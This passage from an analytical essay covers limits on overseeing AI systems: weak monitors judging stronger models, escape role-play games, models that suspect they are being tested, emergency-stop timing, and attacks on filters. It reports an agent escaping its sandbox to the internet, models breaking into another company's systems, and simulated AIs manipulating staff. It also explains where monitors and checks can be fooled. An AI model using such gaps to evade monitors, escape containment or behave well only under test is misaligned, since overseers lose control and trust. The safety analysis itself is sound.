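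The bound requires a complete list of the possible results of every call. Deleting a file has few possible results, at least in a simple file system, but a message to an employee has as many as there are things the employee might do after reading it. The true-or-false facts must also capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this on their logs, but the test can only detect a missing fact, not prove that none is missing. Even if both conditions are met, the bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, because the logs could be unrepresentative by chance.

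### Nobody has a trusted list of options

There is no way to calculate an upper limit on what a more capable AI system could do, as there is for a vehicle's top speed given its engine's power. Tests give only a lower bound, because a system might deliberately do badly or the testers might never think of the task at which it excels. To list every way of breaking into a computer, an overseer would have to know about flaws that no person has found yet.

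If the list of what the adversary can do is incomplete, a correct calculation can still classify a dangerous state as safe. This can happen, for example, when a safety filter is designed for a pursuer slower than the real one. An overseer can be more cautious and assume, for example, that any message might persuade its reader to do anything. But it may then be unable to guarantee safety without blocking all messages, which would make most AI systems useless.

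Some limits do not depend on the adversary's intelligence. For example, a computer without a network connection cannot send data over a network. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, argues that containment should start from the paths that exist, because past behaviour shows only some of them. Suppose the links among four computers alternate. At even steps, computer 0 is linked to 1, and 2 to 3. At odd steps, 0 is linked to 2, and 1 to 3. A defender wants to separate computers 0 and 1 from 2 and 3. If it inspects the network at an even step, it finds no link to block, but data can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

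Takashita simulated the same effect with 16,384 computers whose links rotate through 14 patterns. For 93 per cent of the time, no link connects the two halves, but a defender that wants to separate them permanently has to block 8,192 links. If the defender knows the schedule, it needs to block each link only while that link is live, which takes an average of 585 blocks at a time. But if its clock is one step out, it blocks the wrong links and contains nothing.

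Takashita wrote a checker that traces which parts of a trading program can call which others and compares this with a list of permissions. It found all eight holes that Takashita had planted, while an older check that searched for forbidden names found two. Forbidding named tools did not work well on a coding agent either. For five of ten effects, the agent could still produce the effect through its command line after every tool for it was removed. Tracing the code covers such indirect paths, but it cannot show a path through a hardware flaw or a helpful employee.

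The paper also considers agents that can start other agents. If each agent asks to start b more and the overseer approves a share p of the requests, each agent starts pb others on average. The population can keep growing if that average is above 1. With b = 4, approving 30 per cent of requests gives an average of 1.2, so the population can keep growing even though the overseer refuses most requests. A fixed limit on the total number of starts limits the population at any approval rate.

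### Removing options or detecting their use

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare two ways for a defender to spend money against attackers whose AI systems keep improving. It can detect attacks, or it can remove the option that makes an attack dangerous, for instance by taking away an agent's authority to make irreversible payments. Detection has to keep up with the attacker's capability. If that capability grows at rate g and the defender discounts future costs at rate r, the total cost of detection is

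c / (r − g),

where c is the present yearly cost. With c = $1 million and r = 10 per cent, the total is $10 million if the attacker does not improve, $20 million if g is 5 per cent, and $100 million if g is 9 per cent. At 10 per cent or more, no finite budget is enough. The cost of removing an option does not depend on g, because the defender pays it once. This comparison assumes that the removal is complete, so that no more capable attacker finds another way to do the same thing.

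When the defender can only reduce the danger gradually, its stock of prevention P and the attacker's capability a affect each other:

da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa.

In the first equation, capability grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ, and prevention slows the growth by an amount that depends on θ. In the second, the defender adds prevention at rate π, while each unit of capability reduces it at rate ξ by opening new ways to attack. Prevention therefore grows when capability a is below π/ξ and shrinks when a is above it. Depending on the starting point, either prevention outpaces the attacker's capability, which fades, or prevention runs out and the danger grows without limit.

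The line between these two sets of starting points gives neither side a guarantee, although it looks like the barrier in a pursuit game. Nagaraj and Lee write of their model, "It is not a differential game, and we do not label it one." Both sides follow fixed rules, so the line does not show what would happen if the attacker changed its plan in response to the defender. The model's numbers are also illustrative, and the most important one, the growth rate of the attacker's capability, is unknown.

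### Why no program can judge every other program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can read the code of any possible program, including an AI system, and always determine correctly whether it will ever cause harm. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

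No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a more direct argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A program could contain a copy of the checker, run it on its own code, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

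The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues has little to do with superintelligence, because the program that defeats the checker can be short, simple and far less capable than the checker. They connect the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program on any input. Their proof covers only arbitrary programs, as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out, and an overseer does not have to accept arbitrary programs.

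An overseer does not have to be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues define successful control as allowing a program to run if and only if it is harmless. An overseer that rejects everything it cannot prove safe will reject some harmless programs, but it need never run a harmful one. Their theorem does not rule out such an overseer.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restricting the class of programs. They argue that a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change must run general programs and take in the state of the world, and that existing methods cannot verify such a system. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can build a useful system out of parts simple enough to verify.

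Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components that each have a proof of good behaviour, using only operations that preserve that behaviour, and forcing every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length, one could in principle test it on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice, since a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. A method that needs less computation is to have a judge program examine each output as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless default. The judge has to recognise every unacceptable output, and Melo and colleagues see defining such a judge as the main practical difficulty.

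*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters weaker than the model they screen face computational barriers to catching harmful prompts and outputs.

### Checking an answer without repeating the work

For some tasks, a weak overseer can check work it could not have done itself. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, and reports the result. The method taught in school takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer in a number of steps proportional to n².

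The overseer picks a random column r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final column with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Multiplying a table by a column takes n² multiplications, and the check does this three times, so it takes about 3n² in total.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the system reports (10, 9) for the second row. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (0, 2) and A(Br) is (4, 8), while Cr is (4, 9), so the overseer finds the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (4, 10), so the overseer misses it.

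A wrong answer passes at most half the time. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row i by the size of the error. The difference cannot be zero for both values, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error. If the overseer repeats the test with 20 independent columns, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing every test.

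This is a guaranteed minimum chance of success, like that of the ship that dodges at random. It comes from the overseer's own random choices, so it does not depend on which opponents the overseer has met before. The same minimum applies to every wrong answer that any system could produce, however capable.

The check fails if the system has r before it reports C. If it could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass. Even if the overseer used 20 different choices of r, a system that had them all in advance could construct errors that pass all 20 checks, as long as n is more than 20. The overseer therefore has to receive C first and then draw r from a source that the system can neither predict nor read.

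Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows by the method taught in school takes 10¹² multiplications, while 20 checks take 6 × 10⁹, about 170 times fewer. There are faster ways to multiply large tables, and checking has a smaller advantage over those.

### Asking questions of a stronger system

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover, which may lie. Suppose a formula g has 100 variables, none raised to a power. The prover claims to know the sum of g's values over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. There are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many for the verifier to add up, but the verifier can check the claim in 100 rounds of questions.

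Two variables are enough to show the method. Let g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 1. Its four values are 1, 1, 2 and 5, which sum to 9. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 10.

The verifier asks for the formula in x that remains after summing g over y. The correct formula is 5x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To support its claim, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 6x + 2, whose values add up to 10. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 44, while the correct one gives 37. The prover must then defend another false claim with one fewer variable, that g(7, y) sums to 44 over y. It sends a formula in y, and the verifier picks a random y. Since no variables remain, the verifier can calculate g itself and compare the result with the value of the prover's formula.

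Both formulas in each round are straight lines, and two different lines meet at one point at most, so the prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick that point. With 100 variables and random choices among a million numbers, the prover's chance of ever escaping detection is at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. As in Freivalds's test, the prover must commit to each formula before it sees the next random number.

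In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs let a verifier with limited time check the answers to problems that may take astronomically long to solve. The verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and it can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. One such problem is who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. However, the honest prover may need that astronomical time, and the question must have an exact mathematical form.

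### Setting two systems against each other

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a weak judge could decide between two strong AI systems that argue opposite sides. Suppose one debater states the total of a ledger with a million entries and the other says it is wrong. The first has to give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to the claimed total. The second then picks the half it disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, a single entry is left, and the judge looks it up.

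If the total is wrong, at least one of the two subtotals is wrong in every round, so an honest critic can always follow the error down to a single entry. If the total is right and the first debater gives true subtotals, a dishonest critic has no false subtotal to challenge. In both cases, the judge reaches the right verdict by reading one entry in a million. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play on both sides, debate lets a judge with limited time settle the same large class of problems that Shamir identified.

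Debate gives the slower side an ally as capable as its adversary, but the guarantee depends on the ally opposing the adversary, and two copies of the same model might cooperate against the judge. The judge also has to judge the final step correctly, which is easy when checking a ledger entry and much harder when deciding a question about a person's motives.

An honest debater may also fail to find the error. It can check the ledger by adding up each half, but in a long scientific argument, a dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into many plausible parts, so that neither side can tell which part is false. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only about as much computing power as the original task. Their proofs apply to tasks that can be written as a step-by-step computation, in which some steps may be human judgements.

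### Small proof checkers

An overseer can check a complete formal proof without an honest opponent or hidden random numbers. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, every step of a proof has to follow from a small set of fixed rules. The software that searches for a proof can be enormous and can include an AI system that nobody understands. A much smaller program, called the kernel, checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. The overseer therefore has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the system that found the proof.

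This offers a way around the halting problem. An overseer can require an AI system to supply each program with a proof that, for example, the program never writes outside a certain folder. The overseer uses the kernel to check each proof and rejects any program without a valid one, including some harmless programs, so it does not have to work out whether an arbitrary program is safe.

The guarantee covers only the claim that was proved. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the claim that its output is always in increasing order. To exclude that program, the claim must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The program that never writes outside its folder could still fill the disk or put a misleading report in the folder. Freivalds's test has the same limit, since it confirms that C is the product of A and B but not that A and B hold the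 right data. An overseer can state precisely that a program must not delete a certain database, but nobody has yet stated "causes no harm" in a form that a proof checker could use.

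## Measurements of weaker monitors and of emergency stops

If nobody can state an overseer's aim precisely enough for a proof checker, the overseer has to judge the AI system's behaviour itself or have a weaker model do it. Researchers can measure how well this works by having weaker models monitor stronger ones and counting how often the monitors succeed. When a monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to stop the system in time, and engineers can measure how long stopping it takes.

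### Four games of oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had up to fourteen language models play four games against one another. In each game, one side (Houdini) tries to defeat oversight, and the other (the Guard) tries to stop Houdini.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers play against one secret killer. The killer eliminates a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and then vote out a suspect. The villagers are the Guards, and they win if they vote out the killer before only one villager is left.

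In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard picks the winner from the transcript without seeing the article that contains the answer. Unlike the judge in the proofs about debate, the Guard does not end by checking one small step for itself.

In Backdoor Code, Houdini receives a correct program and hides a fault in it. The altered program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong answer on one input that Houdini chooses. The Guard then judges five separate times whether the code contains a hidden fault, and the majority decides.

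Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. Each side submits five actions per simulated month. A third model, the narrator, decides what happens and, after five months, whether the system has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times.

### How the games measure skill

Engels and colleagues turn the win rates into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each model gets one score as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H, chosen so that the following formula fits the observed win rates as closely as possible:

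probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half its games when the scores are equal, 10 in 11 when it is 400 points ahead, and 1 in 11 when it is 400 points behind.

They then compare these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They expect a model's score in any one game to vary with its general rating in three stages. Below some rating g₁, the model is too weak to play sensibly, so its score stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher rating, g₂, the score rises by α points for each point of general rating. From g₂ upward, the model plays as well as the game allows, so the score is flat again.

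The curve was tested on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' scores followed the three parts of the curve, with some deviations among the weaker models.

The upper flat part is easy to explain here, because the first player can always win. It starts with 1 and then answers each of the opponent's moves with the number that makes the two add up to 5, which brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. A short program that follows this rule and moves first will beat any opponent, however capable.

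None of the four oversight games has a known strategy like this, so the outcome depends on how fast each side improves. In an invented example, the Guard's score is 200 points above Houdini's when both have the same general rating, so the Guard wins 76 per cent of games. If Houdini's general rating then rises by 200 and each point adds 1.5 to its score in the game, the Guard falls 100 points behind and wins 36 per cent. If each point adds only 0.1, the Guard still wins 74 per cent.

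The table shows the pattern Engels and colleagues found in each game and their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Effect of general ability on Guards | Effect on Houdinis | Success at a 400-point gap (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Strong improvement | Weaker improvement | 13.5 |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7 |
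| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Strong improvement | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4 |

At this gap, the judge in Debate is less than two percentage points better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so Debate is not as far ahead of them as it seems.

Stronger models did better as Houdinis in Backdoor Code because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, a stronger model's hidden fault was no more likely to get past the Guard than a weaker model's. The steep slope therefore reflects stronger models' better programming and gives little evidence about whether they deceive better. It might level off once almost every altered program works, unless still stronger models also learn to hide faults better.

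The flat result for Houdinis in Wargames may be partly due to the narrator, which was the same model in every game and kept returning to the same ideas. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, the AI system tried to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who seems to come from a chatbot website. Engels and colleagues also found that strong and weak models used a similar mix of strategies. A narrator's verdict on a plan might also differ from what would happen on a real computer.

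### What a 400-point gap means

On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker one's. The largest gap in the study was 274 points, between a small version of Llama 3.2, rated 1103, and a version of GPT-4o, rated 1377. The success rates at 400 points therefore come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, assuming that neither side reaches a flat part of its curve.

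The rates also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The figures in the table are for the number of steps that Engels and colleagues calculated would give the best result.

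Each added step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first overseer, and each point of general rating adds one point to both sides' scores in the game. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate falls to 56 per cent, and with four, to 52. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent, so splitting up the gap helps only in games where the overseer has an advantage at equal ability.

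The calculation treats the steps as independent. If an early overseer wrongly approves a model that would deceive its developers, that model becomes the next overseer and could wrongly approve its successor on purpose. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors may carry over from one step to the next.

They also consider the case where developers have to repeat the whole process regularly and a single failure means permanent loss of control. As with any defence that has to succeed every time, the chance of keeping control then shrinks with each repetition. With a 1 per cent risk of failure each month, it falls below half in less than six years.

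### Why the scores are averages

Elo cannot express a guarantee, because the formula never gives a probability of exactly 1, however far apart the two scores are. It also describes each player by a single number, so a Guard that misses a random tenth of all hidden faults can have the same score as one that always misses one particular kind. An attacker could exploit the second Guard's weakness every time, just as a single manoeuvre always defeats the interceptor.

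The Houdinis in these games had little opportunity to find such a weakness. In Backdoor Code, Houdini never sees the Guard's verdict, so it cannot learn which faults the Guard misses. Engels and colleagues also had to prompt the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to deceive, because many of the models belong to companies that do not let outsiders retrain them. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often refused to play Wargames, so the results for that game exclude it.

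A stricter test would give one attacker many attempts against the same Guard, show it every verdict and report its final success rate. Even this test would cover only the attacks that attacker found. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable. If the Guard usually stops the older models, that does not establish a limit on how often newer ones could defeat it.

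### Overseers that judge research

An overseer may have to judge plans as well as actions, for example if AI systems propose the research meant to keep later systems safe. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time. *TASTE* estimates that people would agree with them 77 per cent of the time.

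Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55, nine more than random guessing would get on average. Guessing would score at least this high about 4 per cent of the time, and this was the best of several models, so the evidence that the model can judge such proposals at all is weak. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, which scored near or below chance. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance.

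With so few pairs, a score slightly under 50 per cent may be bad luck. But the rerun gives no sign that progress in areas such as mathematics and programming has carried over to this kind of judgement. These models would still be on the lower flat part of the curve that Engels and colleagues use. An overseer that relied on one of them to choose between research plans would do little better than chance, even if nobody were trying to mislead it.

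### When the system suspects a test

All of these measurements assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities about how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December 2026, their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

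Suppose a system behaves well in all 1,000 trials of a test. If the trials are representative, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose that it behaves well on purpose whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96 per cent of trials. Only the other 40 trials are evidence of how it would behave in use, and with 40 trials the limit rises to about 7 per cent. This estimate is pessimistic, because a system can suspect a test without changing what it does. But the overseer cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether the suspicion caused it.

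One response is to look inside the model. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its numerical internal activity into readable text. If the translation is accurate, an overseer could notice that a model suspects it is being tested, or is planning something, even when its output doesn't show it.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in everyday use, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As with the learned safety filters for aircraft, even rare errors in a learned translation could matter if the model tends to end up in the situations where they occur.

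### Detection plus reaction

A monitor that notices every attack is still useless if the response comes too late. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, built a method for protecting computer networks on this point. Let P be the time that an attack needs before it does its damage, D the time that the defender needs to detect it, and R the time from detection until the defender has stopped it. The defence works if

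P > D + R.

This is the race to a fixed target again, with the attacker's travel time on the left and the defender's on the right. Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop. The robbers assume that the police will take two minutes to arrive, and the alarm needs about a second. If the window offers no resistance, the robbers have 121 seconds to steal. If it held for three minutes, the police would arrive before the robbers got in.

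The time a defender has to respond depends on where the alarm is. A sensor on the window goes off at the first blow, so the defender can use all the time that the glass holds. A motion detector inside the shop goes off only after the glass has broken, so the glass adds nothing to P and the defender has only as long as the robbers need to empty the cases.

When damage builds up gradually, the shortfall also shows how much to expect. Schwartau measures the risk to a network by its exposure time, the period when an intruder is free to do damage. He recommends faster detection and reaction because he thinks nobody can measure how long a network's protection will hold.

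A guarantee requires the rule to hold for every possible attack, so it must use the shortest P and the longest D and R rather than averages. If a monitor detects 99 attacks in 100 within ten seconds but never detects the hundredth, D has no upper limit. An overseer also cannot be sure of the shortest P without a complete list of what a more capable AI system can do.

Physical limits can sometimes guarantee a defender a minimum time to respond. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that define it, take up one terabyte, and the only way out of the building is a connection that carries 10 megabytes per second. Copying the weights out then takes 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, however clever the thief is. This holds only if nobody can compress the weights much or carry them out on a disk.

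### Halting a job within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, describes how the stop works. A model produces its output over a series of requests, and the software checks before each one whether the job still has permission to run. Once the control system has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the next request. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because of a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate by reducing this delay.

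If the control system breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the control system is working again. An adversary therefore cannot keep a job running just by disabling that system. This design is suitable only where stopping is safe, which is usually true of a training job but not of a model steering a car. Stopping the model's output also does not by itself undo what the model has already done or stop a program it started earlier.

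The 35 seconds cover only the last part of R, after a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. R also includes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives targets for these earlier stages. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. If each stage took as long as the targets allow, the job would stop after an hour and 35 seconds. The halt itself would take 35 seconds, about 1 per cent of the total.

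Staff have half an hour to check an alarm because acting on false alarms would interrupt harmless jobs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 1 per cent of them. Automatic halts would interrupt ten harmless jobs every day. If staff check first, the harmless jobs keep running, but so does any harmful one. Pausing a job automatically and checking it afterwards keeps R short but causes these interruptions. The news site reports that OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job directly if the risk is high enough.

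OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers of detection that run before people respond: probes that examine the model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent, and a longer automated investigation. According to the August account, this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. Each layer passes on only suspicious cases, which saves computing power but means that later layers cannot catch a problem that an earlier one missed. If three layers each recognised 95 per cent of real problems, independently of one another, only 86 per cent would be flagged by all three.

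### An incident with a known timeline

Delays at these stages can add up. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI reached the public internet from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside service, and staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

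The next table compares this with faster responses to the same alert and with the August targets. To illustrate the possible effect of the delays, the table uses an assumed rate of one agent action per second. I chose this rate for easy arithmetic, and OpenAI has not published it as a measurement.

| Case | Detection | Reaction | Total | Actions at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September incident | 12 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 42 min | 9,720 |
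| August targets plus a 35-second halt | 30 min | 30 min 35 s | 1 h 0 min 35 s | 3,635 |
| Same alert, halt ordered when staff acknowledge it | 12 min | 3 min 35 s | 15 min 35 s | 935 |
| Same alert, automatic halt | 12 min | 35 s | 12 min 35 s | 755 |
| 35-second halt with instant detection | 0 | 35 s | 35 s | 35 |

In September, reaction took more than 90 per cent of the time, so a halt that works on command would have made a large difference. With an automatic halt, detection takes most of the remaining time. Eliminating the 35 seconds would then save less than 5 per cent of the total, whereas detecting the problem in one minute instead of 12 would save 87 per cent.

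The 12 minutes also exclude whatever the agent did before its first success. Under Schwartau's rule, the clock should start at the first attempt, because a defender who notices the attempts can respond while the barrier still holds.

The next incident could take longer than 12 minutes to detect. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Where no monitor is running, an incident can go undetected until someone outside notices the damage. The company tightened its safeguards after July, but the September incident led it to pause training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The automatic stop failed in September, so anyone who had used its intended reaction time as R in the rule would have underestimated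 R by hours.

Whether any of these totals is short enough depends on the harm. In the terabyte example, a thief who had 2 hours and 42 minutes would steal about a tenth of the weights, which may be useless without the rest. But 100 copies of an agent, each deleting records at the assumed rate of one per second, would delete 10,000 records in 100 seconds. A 35-second halt would prevent them from finishing only if detection took less than 65 seconds, and by then they would have deleted most of the records. If the agents worked ten times as fast, they would finish in 10 seconds, before the halt could take effect even if detection were instant.

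When a single action does the harm, halting the system afterward is too late, so the defender has to delay the action itself. For example, if a bank holds every large payment for a day, P for the theft of that money is at least a day, however capable the system that ordered the payment is, provided that the system cannot shorten the hold. The hold has to be longer than the slowest detection and reaction times combined. With OpenAI's August targets and the 35-second halt, a one-hour hold would be 35 seconds too short.

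## Guarantees against attacks on machine-learning models

The monitors and filters that guard an AI system are usually machine-learning models themselves, so an attacker can try to fool them. Researchers have studied such attacks longest on programs that label photographs. An attacker can usually make a program mislabel a photo it had labelled correctly by changing the photo too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

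Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. Suppose a program multiplies each of a photo's 50,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by +1 or −1, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If an attacker changes every value by 1 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 50,000. Changing every value by 1 in a random direction would typically move the total by only about √50,000, or 224, because most of the changes cancel out. A program can therefore cope well with random errors and still fail against deliberate changes of the same size.

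The size of a change is calculated by dividing each pixel's change by 255, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. A change of size 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The attack on the cat program has a size of 0.88.

### The attacker moves second

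Let m(x) be the lead that the correct label has over its nearest rival when the model sees the input x. The defender chooses a model, and the attacker then chooses a change δ of size r or less. The best lead that the defender can guarantee is

max over models of min over allowed changes of m(x + δ).

As in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the adversary knows the defender's move before choosing its own. This assumption is realistic here as well as cautious, because a company may leave a released model unchanged for months while attackers experiment on it.

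Knowing the defence helps even an attacker who is no more skilled than the defender. Suppose both sides know the same ten kinds of attack, and the defender can train a model to stop any nine of them. If the defender chooses at random which attack to leave out, and the attacker gets one attempt without examining the model, the attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who can examine the model first succeeds every time. An attacker who can't examine it but can try all ten attacks also succeeds, as long as the model stays the same. In Freivalds's test the overseer has this advantage, because it moves second.

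The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks its own model and retrains it with the successful attacks added to the training data. Cohen and colleagues point out that defenders can usually show only that a particular attack failed against such a model. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) chose 12 well-known defences for language models and fully or substantially broke all of them.

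### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing was the first method to give guarantees for large image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote on the labels the model gives them. Lecuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method, and Cohen and colleagues later found the largest guarantee that the vote alone can justify.

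In an example with two labels, the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model labels a noisy copy correctly with probability p. An attacker changes the input by a distance d, which shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. The defender knows only p, so it has to assume that the inputs the model mislabels lie where the shift does the most harm.

Let s be how far a copy lies from the original input in the direction of the attack. The attack multiplies the probability of getting that copy by

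exp((ds − d²/2)/σ²),

which rises with s. In the worst case, then, the model gives the wrong label to every copy beyond some cut-off in that direction and the right label to all the others. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a share p of the copies to lie below the cut-off, it has to be at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the attack, the centre of the cloud is d closer to it, and the share of correct labels is

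Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is more than half, so the correct label still wins the vote, if

d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. An attack of size 1 could reduce the share of correct labels from 99 per cent to 63 per cent at worst, which is still a majority, but an attack of size 1.2 could reduce it to 47 per cent.

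The proof assumes nothing about how the model works or how the attacker searches for changes, so it holds against an attacker of any skill, including one who knows everything about the model. The radius is also the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone, because any larger change would fool some model with the same p.

In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If the model labels all of 10,000 noisy copies correctly, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to 1.9. The remaining 0.1 per cent chance of error comes from the defender's random draws, so the attacker cannot exploit it by choosing a cleverer change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, still consider an error rate of up to 0.1 per cent too high where a certificate has to be absolute.

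### How far the certificates reach

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the photos harder to recognise. At the highest noise level they used, the model labelled 44 per cent of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 67 per cent at the lowest.

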